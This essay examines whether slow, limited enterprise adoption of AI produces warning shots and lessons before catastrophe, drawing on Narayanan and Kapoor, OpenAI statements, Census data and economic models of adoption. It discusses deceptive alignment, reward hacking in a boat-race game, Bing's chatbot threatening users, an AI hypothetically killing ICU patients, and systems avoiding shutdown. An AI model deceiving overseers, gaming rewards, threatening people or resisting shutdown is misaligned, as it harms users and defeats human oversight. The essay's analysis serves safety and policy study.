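# Slow enterprise adoption of AI as a source of warning shots and institutional learning

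## The argument and its five premises

Enterprise adoption of AI is the use of AI by companies and public bodies in their own work. Examples include a hospital that runs software to flag patients at risk of sepsis and an insurer whose staff draft letters with a chatbot. Developing AI is a separate activity, and only a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, do it at the frontier. Adopters usually try a system on a few tasks, limit what it can access or change, and widen its role if the trial goes well.

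The argument for welcoming slow adoption, even though it delays the benefits of AI, is that AI systems will fail in ways nobody predicted, and it is better for them to fail while they do minor work under supervision than after they have taken over payments or power grids. An early failure may act as a warning shot, an event short of catastrophe that gives people reason to expect something much worse and could move them to prevent it. More often it will teach a firm a routine lesson about permissions or testing. Either way, firms and regulators gain experience before AI can do catastrophic damage, such as mass death or a permanent loss of human control over AI systems. The argument has several premises that can be assessed separately, and some are much better supported than others.

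### From invention to diffusion

The argument depends on a gap between what AI can do and what organisations do with it. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes that gap with four terms. *Invention* is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models. *Innovation* is the development of products that use those methods. In a conversation with the publisher Tim O'Reilly, Narayanan calls this stage "product development", which is harder to confuse with invention. *Adoption* is the decision of a person, team or firm to use the technology. *Diffusion* is the wider social process through which adoption spreads, and for a disruptive enough technology it can require changes in firms' structure, social norms and law.

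Progress at one stage need not produce progress at the next. In slides that share the essay's title, Narayanan proposes a different measure for each stage: benchmarks for AI methods, studies of whether a product helps its users, surveys for early adoption, and economic statistics for the slow adaptation that follows. A model can improve greatly on a benchmark while the economic statistics stay flat. Electricity followed a similar pattern. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the economic historian Paul David, who found that the productivity gains from electric power took nearly forty years to appear after Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings around the production line, and they then also had to change how they hired, trained and managed workers.

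Safety concerns slow adoption further where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about fifty uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting criminal risk or child maltreatment, and found that most relied on statistical techniques that were decades old. They illustrate the reason with a sepsis prediction tool from Epic, a maker of hospital software. The tool looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and swamped physicians with false alarms. One of the signals in its training data was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. That signal predicts sepsis well in old records but doesn't help a physician who is still deciding whether to treat. The flaw became apparent only when hospitals used the tool. The argument for slow adoption relies on events like this,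 though for the patients it was not a small one.

Not everyone accepts electricity as the right comparison. An objection in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to the essay, is that smartphones, search and social media are closer relatives of AI, and these took years to spread where electricity took decades. The same reply contains a sharper point: slow adoption is a fact about institutions, and reveals nothing about the thing they are adopting. For the purpose of learning from small failures, this objection does less harm than it might seem to, because the argument relies on the pace of institutions and has no need for AI to resemble electricity. But it does block one tempting inference. Slow uptake is no evidence that the systems still waiting for uptake are weak or safe. (Narayanan and Kapoor hold that risks arise mainly from deployment, so that the speed of progress in methods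 matters little by itself.)

### Why a company limits an agent

An agent is an AI system that acts through software tools. It can open files, send messages and change records, whereas a chatbot returns text and a person decides what to do with it. So a company that uses an agent has to decide what the agent may do without asking.

A hypothetical wholesaler receives 2,000 supplier invoices a month. Its AI agent reads each invoice as it arrives by email, finds the matching purchase order and drafts a payment in the accounting system. The agent cannot send the payment. A clerk compares the draft with the invoice and either releases the money or rejects the draft. The agent also cannot add a supplier or change the bank details on file, the two things a fraudster would most want it to do.

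Suppose the agent misreads the punctuation in a bill for €1,250 and drafts a payment of €125,000. The clerk rejects the draft and loses two minutes, and the draft stays in the system for anyone who wants to know how often this happens. If the agent had been free to pay, it would have overpaid the supplier by €123,750, and an honest supplier would have returned the money after some weeks of correspondence. The agent makes the same error in both cases, and the limit on its authority changes only the consequences.

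A company has ordinary reasons for such a limit. It bears the loss itself, and it cannot know the agent's error rate on its own invoices until the agent has worked through some of them. A vendor's test results are a poor substitute, as the hospitals with the sepsis tool found. Accounting departments also tend to have one person prepare a payment and another approve it, so the limit follows a rule much older than AI. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the general principles, including "least privilege", a cybersecurity rule that gives each user or program only the access its task requires, and making actions reversible wherever possible. They expect market forces to push companies this way, since poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth running, but they also want regulation to reinforce the market.

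Limits loosen with experience. After six months without problems, the wholesaler might let the agent pay known suppliers up to €500 without approval, and later up to €5,000. Narayanan and Kapoor treat this kind of progression as a basic feature of how organisations adopt technology, in which a system has to perform reliably in less critical settings before anyone gives it consequential decisions. They also warn that if a person must approve every action, either the approval becomes a formality or the company loses out to a less scrupulous competitor. The wholesaler's clerk sees about a hundred drafts each working day, nearly all of them correct, and she probably reads the last one less carefully than the first. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore put more weight on audits, live monitoring, and mechanisms that stop a system automatically when it crosses a preset threshold.

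### The five premises

The argument that small incidents, such as a rejected invoice, can help protect against catastrophe needs five premises. The first concerns "bounded" deployment, which means using an AI system with limits on its tasks, permissions, data or independence so that one failure can do only limited damage.

1. Slow, bounded adoption makes failures small and early.
2. People notice those failures, trace them to AI and record them.
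3. Firms and regulators turn the records into better practice and rules.
4. Small failures share causes with catastrophic ones, so the lessons carry over.
5. The lessons arrive before AI can cause a catastrophe.

The argument needs all five premises to conclude that slow adoption protects against the worst outcomes, which is the claim that makes it interesting. If one premise fails, the rest can still have value. Better invoice processing, for example, is worth having even if it has no bearing on catastrophe.

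Premise 1 contains a tension, because limits keep failures small, but finding failures early takes a lot of use. If a rare error affects one invoice in 100,000, a wholesaler processing 2,000 invoices a month will wait fifty months on average to meet it. A clean record is also weaker evidence than it looks. If an agent handles *n* invoices and errors strike independently with probability *p*, the chance of a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives $p \approx 3/n$, the highest error rate reasonably consistent with the record. A month of 2,000 perfect invoices therefore rules out error rates above roughly 0.15%, but not lower ones. A thousand wholesalers would together meet the rare error within days, but they would all learn from it only if someone noticed it and shared the record.

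Premise 2, that somebody will do so, is easier to believe in some industries than in others. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport with social media. When a self-driving car hits someone, it is fairly clear which product failed, and the maker's reputation suffers at once. Even researchers still dispute the harms attributed to recommendation algorithms. An invoice agent is closer to the car, while a system that quietly skews which job applicants get an interview is closer to the recommendation algorithm.

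Automated trading offers at least one encouraging example of records being turned into rules (premise 3). In the "flash crash" of 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Automated high-frequency trading is thought to have played a part, and new curbs followed, such as circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically. But Narayanan and Kapoor also observe that much of what an organisation knows is tacit and unwritten, so each sector, or even each organisation, may have to go through its own cycle of trying a system and improving it. They give this as a reason why AI will spread slowly, but it is also a reason to expect lessons about AI to spread slowly, which the argument for slow adoption has to count as a drawback.

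Most of the disagreement about catastrophic risk concerns premise 4, the claim that small and catastrophic failures share causes. Narayanan and Kapoor defend it with the example of a robot told to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible. If the robot takes the order literally, it may ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners will shut it down and redesign it long before anyone puts it in charge of something important. This is persuasive for over-literal systems but less so for deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during testing and early use and turns harmful once it has enough power. Such a system would pass the early trials, so a lack of failures in minor work would be uninformative or misleading. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem for developers to address during development and throughout deployment, and they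 expect AI to help detect it. Premise 4 therefore depends on whether the dangerous failures of advanced AI are larger versions of the ones companies already see or a separate kind that stays hidden in small-scale use.

Premise 5 is that the lessons arrive before dangerous capability does. A slow adopter controls only when the lessons arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that safety regulation could come too late if AI were adopted very rapidly in consequential tasks, though as of 2025 they had seen no example of this. They say much less about what happens if adoption stays slow while the most capable systems keep advancing.

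### Who holds versions of the argument

Neither Narayanan and Kapoor nor OpenAI set out the five premises in this form, and each would quarrel with some of the wording.

Narayanan and Kapoor supply the picture of slow diffusion and a policy they call resilience, a term they take from the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens for a system's capacity to deal with harm. They argue that because regulators cannot foresee the risks of AI well enough to rule them out in advance, governments should prepare to absorb failures and learn from them. They recommend requirements to report adverse events, early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. In their essay they forecast slow diffusion but do not recommend it, and Narayanan urges governments in his slides to promote diffusion. They see dangers in both excessive caution and haste, and their example of haste is New York City's chatbot, which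 told businesses to break the law.

OpenAI calls its version iterative deployment, which means releasing each system, learning from what happens and using the lessons in the next. *How we think about safety and alignment* gives the company's fullest reasoning. OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across cognitive tasks, to arrive as a sudden jump. In that case, developers could only practise for that moment, and should treat present systems with more caution than their power deserves. OpenAI did so in 2019, when it at first withheld GPT-2, an early language model. It now sees AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. If progress is continuous, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, so deployment "aids rather than opposes safety".

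This is a case for early and wide release, which is nearly the opposite of slow uptake. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, says that OpenAI wants to put truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible, and that society has to contend with each successive level of capability, which takes time. OpenAI relies on modest steps between models to keep failures small, so that a million people may use a new model at once and still meet only slightly new problems. The cautious company relies instead on limiting the agent's permissions, which works even if the model behind the agent is far more capable than the last one. A firm might well use both safeguards, but it can also have one without the other, and a tightly limited agent built on a very capable model may give its owner little idea of what that model would do without the limits.

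Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its own history, as Fortune (2025) reported. In his view, its account of iterative deployment subtly favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. That puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to wait, and small failures rarely provide such evidence. OpenAI itself qualifies an assumption in premise 4, calling insights from earlier models useful but "not definitive" for future ones.

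During 2026 the company's use of the phrase moved some way towards bounded deployment. In OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026), the deployment is limited, monitored use of a model by OpenAI's own staff. The model could work unattended for long periods. When it behaved in unwanted ways that the company's tests had missed, OpenAI suspended access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited use. Two OpenAI statements from November continue in this direction. *Managing frontier AI risk* assigns safeguards to three phases: sealed test environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment at scale after release. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman write that keeping people in control is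 a reason both to continue building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

### How slow and how bounded adoption is now

The best regular measure of adoption in the United States is the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which the Census Bureau sends to 200,000 businesses every two weeks, out of a pool of 1.2 million. Until November 2025, as the Federal Reserve (2026) explains in a note on AI adoption, the bureau asked firms whether they used AI in producing goods or services. Since then it has asked about AI in any business function, including accounting and marketing. The new question produces higher numbers, so a chart that ignores the change exaggerates growth.

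On the new question, 17.3% of businesses used AI in the first half of November 2025. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports a share between 17% and 20% from mid-December to early May. The share reached 24.6% in the survey of 21 September to 4 October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied. It therefore rose about seven percentage points in eleven months. If it kept rising at that rate, half of American businesses would be using AI around the end of 2029.

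Averages across firms obscure differences by size because they count every firm equally. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the turn of the year, but 32% did when firms were weighted by number of employees. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, the software developer Willison (2026) charted the October data by firm size. AI use was 40.7% among firms with at least 250 employees and 23.8% among those with 20 to 49.

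Other measures of adoption are higher. More than half of all businesses paid for an AI product or service by September 2026, according to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. That figure seems to come from the payments company Ramp, whose customers may not be representative of American businesses. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the 18% of firms at the end of 2025 with the roughly 41% of individuals who reported using generative AI for work that November. Big firms account for part of the difference. Employees using chatbots that their employers never formally adopted may account for another part, and failures in that use are unlikely to be recorded.

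Whether adoption is slow depends on the comparison. Allen notes that the adoption rate on the old Census question grew by 68% in the year to September 2025, much faster than electrification spread. But the depth of use remains low. Narayanan and Kapoor made this point about 2024, when 40% of American adults used generative AI but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. A Goldman Sachs survey from August 2026 suggests a similar pattern among small businesses. The bank questioned 2,473 alumni of its training programme for small-business owners. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% used AI, up from 56% in 2024, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. Most users relied on standalone chatbots. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) adds that only 18% used agents and 73% spent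 nothing or less than $100 a month. These owners sought out business training, so they are probably keener on AI than most.

For now, adoption in small firms is bounded mostly because a chatbot in a browser tab cannot take actions such as paying an invoice, not because the firms have decided what an agent may do. Around 74% of the AI-using owners in the Goldman Sachs survey had no formal policy on how employees may use the technology. These firms' failures will probably be small, as premise 1 requires, but nobody may be responsible for recording them. The surveys are less useful for large companies because they cover the number of users but not the permissions given to agents.

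## What counts as a warning shot

The clerk who rejects the wholesaler's €125,000 draft payment has seen an AI system fail early and with little harm, which fits premise 1. Hardly anyone would call this a warning shot, because a misread comma is no reason to expect a catastrophe.

The term "warning shot" describes what an event implies, whereas several related terms describe what happened. An accident is an unintended event that does harm, such as an overpayment that a dishonest supplier keeps. In a near miss, serious harm could have happened but did not, as when a nurse notices that a drug order is ten times too large. In a laboratory demonstration, researchers observe a troubling behaviour under controlled conditions where it cannot hurt anyone. A routine product fault is a defect whose consequences people already understand and can repair without changing their opinion of the technology.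 Any of these except a routine fault can also be a warning shot, though people often disagree about whether a particular fault is routine.

The metaphor is loose because a soldier fires a warning shot deliberately to communicate a threat, whereas nobody intends an AI failure as a message, so observers have to interpret it. Writers also disagree about how bad the event must be. Some have applied the term to a computer game. Others, who write about threats to human survival, reserve it for a global catastrophe that raises concern and so makes a worse one less likely, and they call anything milder a "warning sign". By that definition, no failure inside a single company could qualify.

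### Whether laboratory findings count

OpenAI trained an AI system to play a boat-racing game, and the boat went round in circles collecting power-ups instead of finishing the course. This harmless failure is an example of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure a system is trained or tested on without doing what its designers wanted.

The boat came up in the comments on *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, a post by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, written when GPT-3 was still a leading language model. Hubinger proposed a strict definition, under which a warning shot for a given problem is a case where a deployed model causes obvious, real-world harm because of that problem. A deployed model that does damage while trying to evade detection would count as a warning shot for deception, even if the damage falls far short of a takeover, but deception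 that researchers find in testing would not.

One commenter counted the boat race anyway, as a minor warning shot about specifying the wrong reward. This commenter's test was whether an event "could create consensus amongst experts", which a problem caught during training might do. Another commenter had assumed that a warning shot required a death or the loss of millions of dollars. On that view, there will be plenty of evidence of danger anyway, and the purpose of a warning shot is to wake up people whom the evidence has not moved. Hubinger accepted that the disagreement was partly about the term's meaning, but he still saw a difference between having studied reactor meltdowns in the laboratory and having Chernobyl as an example.

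These definitions suit different audiences. Experts can learn from a test result that would not move a legislator. An event can also be useful without teaching experts anything, as the boat race was. Alex Irpan, a researcher in reinforcement learning (the method used to train the boat), at first found the fuss over it irritating because the point seemed so obvious. He later conceded that he knew of no more compelling video of the problem.

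The commenter who counted the boat race also estimated the chances of more serious warnings. The estimates assume that AI improves without sudden jumps, and that nobody has solved the underlying problem by the time AI systems could do the damage in question. They were 95% for deception that mostly costs trust, such as a cleaning robot that sweeps dust under the rug, 90% for something comparable to a crime, such as embezzlement, 60% for a major event such as the destruction of a building, and 20% for an attempt to take over the world that fails. These are one person's guesses, and their author thought some of the examples implausible. But they suggest an uncomfortable pattern, in which the events most likely to persuade people are the least likely to come in time. Most enterprise failures would belong with the dust under the rug. (Hubinger expected no warning shot at all for deception, since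 a model that wanted power could wait until it was able to succeed.)

Hubinger's boundary between the laboratory and the world has since become harder to draw. OpenAI's long-running model, for example, misbehaved in 2026 while only the company's own staff were using it. If such events count as warning shots, a developer's internal use can produce warnings without any outside company adopting the model, which weakens the case for slow enterprise adoption as their source.

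### Microsoft's Bing chatbot

Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023. Within days, users were sharing insults and threats they had received from the chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney. *Bing chat is blatantly aggressively misaligned*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collected examples. The *‘Bing Sydney AI’ directory*, a web page of links about the episode, lists headlines about a chatbot that named its enemies and threatened them with harm and lawsuits.

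People drew opposite conclusions from the same screenshots. The blogger Zvi reported in *AI #1*, a roundup of that week's events, that a number of people were newly alarmed about AI. One LessWrong writer titled a post *Bing chat is the AI fire alarm*. In this literature, a fire alarm is an event that makes it common knowledge that AI threatens human survival. Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive responsible for Bing, treated the chatbot's replies as bugs to patch.

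The pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2024) argues in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". People call an event that does real harm a disaster, so by definition nothing bad happens in a warning shot. Anyone who sees danger in such an event has inferred it, and someone else can see the same event as a minor bug. A sceptic who promises to worry about AI after a warning shot therefore hasn't said what would convince them.

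Gwern adds that early attempts at deception or manipulation will look inept, and even endearing, like a small child who threatens to kill someone. Adults can laugh at the child because children very reliably grow up into people who don't kill anyone. People laugh just as easily at AI systems, without comparable grounds for confidence. Near misses are no more decisive. Some people conclude from the close calls of the Cold War that the world was lucky, while others conclude that the danger was exaggerated because no nuclear war followed. People also have an incentive to prefer the comfortable reading, because taking a warning seriously usually means stopping something profitable. Safety researchers call the result "normalization of deviance", in which each departure from safe practice that does no harm comes to seem normal. After a plant explodes, investigators can then find many earlier warnings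 that nobody acted on.

According to Gwern, Bing followed this course. Microsoft repeatedly patched the chatbot without fixing anything fundamental, and the public turned its Sydney persona into a joke, with songs and memes. By 2024 people could get a similar persona out of a new Meta model, and hardly anyone cared.

Gwern's definition is too narrow in one respect. It excludes harm, whereas Hubinger's definition requires it, and there is no reason why an event cannot be a small disaster and a warning of a larger one. Nor does it follow that a conclusion is arbitrary. A diagnosis is also a conclusion, and doctors often agree on one because they settled beforehand what the symptoms indicate. Probability theory gives a way to state what people would have to settle. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that AI will cause a catastrophe and $e$ the event. Then

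$$\frac{P(H\mid e)}{P(\neg H\mid e)}=\frac{P(e\mid H)}{P(e\mid \neg H)}\times\frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}$$

The first factor on the right, the likelihood ratio, measures how strong a warning the event is. Someone who expects badly tuned chatbots to make threats whether or not AI is dangerous will put the ratio for Bing close to 1 and hardly change their mind. Someone who thinks only an industry unable to control its products would release Sydney will put it much higher. Both estimates depend on assumptions held before February 2023, so the screenshots could not settle the disagreement.

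The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock and colleagues asked people who disagreed about AI risk what would change their estimates. The sceptics put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 0.1%. They would raise it to 1% if evaluators found an AI system able to replicate itself and avoid shutdown, but only to 0.25% after a series of escalating disasters that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion in damage. Perhaps they expected disasters on that scale to provoke a strong response, which would lower the remaining risk. Either way, the test result would raise their estimate more than the disasters would, which is one reason to count laboratory findings as warning shots.

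### Failures as cases for engineers

A failure can be useful without alarming anyone. A reader of Zvi's roundup called the Bing chatbot a great potential "model organism" of misalignment. In biology, a model organism is a species, such as the fruit fly, that is convenient to study and teaches lessons about other species. Engineers could have examined Bing's training, hidden instructions and use of search results to find out which of them produced the threats.

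Gwern suggests that Sydney-like behaviour reappeared in later models because their training data included a lot of internet discussion of Sydney. If so, one useful and quite specific lesson is that a failure in one product can spread to its successors through their training data. Developers who know this can filter for it without needing a public scandal first.

But engineers need the details, and the same reader was infuriated that neither Microsoft nor OpenAI, which supplied the underlying model, had explained what went wrong. The companies kept the evidence to themselves, and the public disagreed about what the screenshots meant. So this route from failure to learning can also fail, for a different reason from the one that worried Gwern.

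Lessons learned by engineers also tend to lead to engineering fixes. A developer will filter its training data because the cost is modest and the product improves. Delaying a profitable model by a year is a much larger sacrifice that one firm will rarely make alone, so it usually takes pressure from governments or the public. Small failures can therefore strongly support premise 3 for ordinary practice without producing the agreement that expensive precautions require.

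### Eight criteria for an effective warning

In 2026 a group of writers who favour an immediate halt to the development of more capable general AI listed what an event would need in order to produce effective action:

- Likely: the event has to be plausible enough that people can expect it to happen.
- Timely: it has to happen while people can still prevent the catastrophe.
- Visceral: people have to notice it and feel its force.
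- Sudden: its effects have to arrive within a short time, because people get used to gradual change.
- Unexpected: it has to surprise its audience enough to make them re-examine their beliefs.
- Attributed to AI: people have to believe that AI caused it, whether or not it did.
- Producing backlash: it has to turn people against continued AI development and not make them want more of it.
- Response available: somebody has to have a workable policy ready, with well-placed advocates.

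The group then graded several commonly discussed events on every criterion except the last, which depends more on preparation than on the event. A pandemic that someone caused with AI's help would be visceral and sudden. But scientists have not settled the origin of COVID-19, and a pathogen designed with AI might show no sign of AI's involvement. Governments would also want AI to help with the response, so there might be no backlash against AI.

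Cyberattacks on infrastructure show that an incident's emotional impact on the public depends little on its technical severity. In 2015 hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security profession remember it. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. They never reached the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the pipeline down, and many people remember the petrol queues that followed across the Southeast.

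The group concluded that there may well be no warning shot that leads to an appropriate response, and that policymakers should not wait for one. This conclusion depends partly on a demanding idea of an appropriate response. Under the backlash criterion, an event gets a lower grade if it leads people to strengthen society's defences instead of restraining AI development. Narayanan and Kapoor, who want governments to absorb failures and learn from them, would count the same outcome as a success. A reader who shares their view of the risks can accept all the grades and still reject the group's conclusion.

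### A bounded failure on the same scale

Suppose the wholesaler now lets its agent pay known suppliers up to €5,000 without approval. One weekend the agent pays 40 invoices twice, at an average of €1,500 each, and the firm is €60,000 short on Monday. Most of the suppliers return the money.

Such errors are likely, and the payment log makes it easy to blame the agent, though outsiders might hear only of "a software problem". Whether the event is timely depends on how far AI has advanced by the time cautious firms let agents make payments. It does badly on most of the other criteria. Nobody gets hurt, and the loss is small because the limit worked. The error hardly surprises the firm, which set the limit because it expected errors. It isn't sudden for society either, because other wholesalers have similar errors months apart. The finance director will probably add a check for duplicate payments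 and keep the agent, so there is unlikely to be much backlash.

There is a serious tension in the case for slow adoption, because the limits that keep failures small also make them less visceral, and gradual exposure takes away the surprise. A careful firm learns more from such failures than a careless one, but its care also gives the public less to react to. A limit that works can even encourage the firm to loosen it. After three harmless mistakes, each repaired, the finance director may propose raising the payment limit to €20,000, with a fair amount of evidence to support her. That might be sound learning or normalization of deviance, and she can't tell which from the payment log alone.

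The tension weakens if many firms fail at once. In *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, Hubinger predicts that most organisations will use copies of a few advanced systems, because training a new one costs much more than running an existing one. If a faulty update caused the same double payments at 5,000 wholesalers over one weekend, they would pay out €300 million in error. That failure would be sudden and hard to blame on anything but AI, and it would make the news. It would also no longer be small, even though every firm had stayed within its limit.

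A campaigner for a pause in AI development describes a hypothetical case with far more harm and a cause that is much harder to identify. An AI system that controls machines in intensive-care units calculates that costs and suffering would be lowest if the patients were dead, so it kills several thousand of them. The news comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a bad firmware update, and lawyers look for whichever explanation protects their clients. Commentators complain about the state of hospital technology, and one victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the cause, many people have settled on another explanation. Some reject the finding, and others debate whether such patients should have been on life support. When something similar happens again, people worry less because they have heard it before.

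The story makes the cause somewhat easier to miss than it would be in reality. Thousands of unexplained deaths would bring in investigators looking for a common factor, and it would be hard to miss that every affected hospital used the same supplier's software. The campaigner allows for this by supposing that the system killed in many different ways. Even so, the case shows that severe harm may not serve as a warning if nobody can quickly connect it to AI.

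If each hospital let the system adjust machines only within a range that doctors had set, and logged every adjustment, the system might instead kill two patients in one ward before a nurse switched it off. Doctors would find the cause within days, and thousands of deaths would be avoided. But two deaths in one ward would look like a local failure of care. The hospital would learn to distrust the system, and the rest of the country would probably hear nothing unless another hospital with the same software compared its logs.

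## Whether slower adoption produces more learning or less

A hospital group that tries new intensive-care software in one ward instead of fifty puts fewer patients at risk, but it also has fewer patients in whom a fault could show up. Premise 1 claims that slow, bounded adoption makes failures small and early, yet the limit that keeps failures small may also make them appear later.

Economists who have modeled this trade-off disagree about whether a cautious society should adopt a new technology quickly or wait, mostly because they make different assumptions about how people learn of its harms. In some models, people learn by using the technology, so more use gives more evidence. In others, research and time reveal the harms whether or not anyone adopts it.

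### Harms that appear only in use

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) is the most direct challenge to slow adoption. In its model, a planner decides how much of the economy adopts AI in each of two periods. Each unit of adoption brings a benefit $b$ per period. If AI is harmful, each unit also does damage $d$, which is larger than $b$, so the planner would abandon AI if she knew it was harmful. She starts with only a probability $\mu$ that it is.

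Gans assumes that the harm surfaces with a probability equal to the first-period adoption rate, $x_1$. If AI is harmful and a tenth of the economy uses it, the planner has one chance in ten of finding out by the end of the period. If she sees nothing, she lowers her estimate to

$$\tilde\mu=\frac{\mu(1-x_1)}{\mu(1-x_1)+(1-\mu)}$$

The numerator is the probability that AI is harmful and nobody has noticed yet. The denominator adds the probability that it is harmless.

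Suppose the benefit is 1, the damage is 4 and the planner's initial probability of harm is 0.3. Her discount factor is 0.9, so a benefit next period is worth nine tenths of the same benefit now. Adopting AI everywhere has an expected value of $1-0.3\times4=-0.2$ per period, so she would never adopt it if she could learn nothing from doing so. If 10% of the economy adopts and no harm appears, her estimate falls only to 0.278. At 50% adoption it falls to 0.176, and at full adoption a period without harm proves that AI is harmless.

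She will continue into the second period only if her estimate is below 0.25, the point at which expected damage equals the benefit. A 10% trial can't lower her estimate that far, so she stops afterwards whatever happens, with an expected loss of 0.02. Adoption has to reach 22% before a clean record could change her mind, and about 30% before the trial has a positive expected value over both periods. That value is 0.125 at 50% adoption and 0.43 at full adoption. With full adoption she loses 0.2 now but has a 70% chance of learning that she can safely collect the benefit next period, and that chance is worth 0.63 today.

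So in this case the best choice is to adopt everywhere or not at all, and a timid trial is worse than either. Full adoption is worthwhile whenever

$$\mu<\frac{(1+\delta)b}{d+\delta b}$$

where $\delta$ is the discount factor. With these numbers the limit is about 0.39. (The manuscript prints the denominator as $d-\delta b$, which contradicts its own proof. That version would put the limit at 0.61, and a planner who started at 0.5 would adopt everywhere at an expected loss of 0.55.)

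All of this assumes that the planner can withdraw AI after bad news. If first-period adopters can't go back, full adoption has an expected value of −0.38, because she learns the truth but can't act on it. Partial adoption loses less, but even the best level, around 38%, loses 0.065 on average, so she does not adopt.

The planner adopts gradually when she is less worried and adoption is still irreversible. With an initial risk estimate of 0.26, which is too high to justify adoption without learning, her best choice is to let about 47% of the economy adopt and bring in the rest if no harm appears. At 0.2, she would adopt everywhere if she expected to learn nothing, but because she expects to learn, she stops at about 69% and waits.

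Gans summarizes in a two-by-two table how the chance to learn changes first-period adoption, compared with a world in which the planner can learn nothing. He calls discovering harms without deployment "lab learning." An optimistic planner is one who would adopt AI based on her initial estimate alone.

| | Reversible adoption | Irreversible adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Learning by doing | Faster | Slower if optimistic, faster if pessimistic |
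| Lab learning | No change | Slower if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

The published article, Gans (2025), keeps the conclusion that learning by doing generally favours faster adoption. "Faster" means that learning adds to the value of adopting, but a planner who is pessimistic enough still won't adopt. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of the article, points out that a pause makes sense only if people can learn something during it.

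Gans assumes that a sign of harm settles the question, so the planner stops as soon as she sees one. This simplification makes learning by doing look better than it is. The threats from Microsoft's Bing chatbot did not settle the question, and a planner who argues for two years about whether she has seen a sign of harm gains much less from finding it early.

Gans's examples, such as misinformation and disruption to schools, also differ from the failures that companies usually meet, because they depend on how people change their behaviour once AI is widespread. A new social media algorithm, for instance, might look harmless in a short test but have broader effects after release. Tests and small trials are bad at finding such harms. They are much better at detecting that an agent misreads commas, because that failure doesn't depend on anyone changing their behaviour.

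### Harms that time reveals

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) give nearly the opposite advice in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, every sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses. If so, this disaster arrives at a random time and damages the sectors using the technology at that point, some of which can't switch back. The damage is proportional to the technology's quality, because more capable AI can do more harm.

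As long as no disaster arrives, the planner becomes more optimistic. If the initial probability of a disaster is $\mu_0$ and disasters arrive at rate $\lambda$, her estimate after $t$ quiet years is

$$\mu(t)=\frac{\mu_0e^{-\lambda t}}{\mu_0e^{-\lambda t}+(1-\mu_0)}$$

Acemoglu and Lensman's model uses Gans's formula with time in place of adoption. They illustrate it with a 20% initial probability that a disaster is coming and an average wait of 20 years if it is. The planner's estimate of that probability then falls to about 13% after ten years without a disaster, 8% after twenty and 3% after forty, even if nobody has adopted the technology.

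Since evidence accumulates anyway, the planner should let the sectors with the least to lose adopt first and add others as her confidence grows. In the illustration, damages range from one to five times a sector's output, and half the sectors can't switch back. If the new technology raises growth by 0.6 percentage points, full adoption takes about 40 years, and no sector adopts for roughly the first 18.

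When a technology improves faster, the best adoption path can be slower. With a growth advantage of 1.8 percentage points, adoption on the best path starts after about 9 years but takes almost 60 to complete. Damages grow with capability, so a later disaster is much worse. Rapid growth also puts more of the technology's value in the distant future, so a delay of a few years loses relatively little of it.

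"Regulating Transformative Technologies", by Acemoglu and Lensman, is the best-known economic case for slow adoption of AI, but it gives little support to the idea that slow adoption generates useful failures. The only failure in its model is a possible disaster, and how widely the technology is used doesn't affect when people learn of it. Slow adoption protects society because fewer sectors are locked into the technology when the news comes. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption about learning by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. They acknowledge that early adoption might help people learn, and say this might justify experiments in a few sectors.

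Acemoglu and Lensman also show why companies may not be cautious enough on their own. A wholesaler whose AI pays an invoice twice bears the loss, so it has good reason to adopt slowly. But a social media platform might profit from AI disinformation that damages democracy. When part of the damage falls on others, firms adopt too early, and the most dangerous sectors may even adopt first. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that regulators could let low-damage sectors adopt freely and hold back the others until a set date, an arrangement they call a regulatory sandbox.

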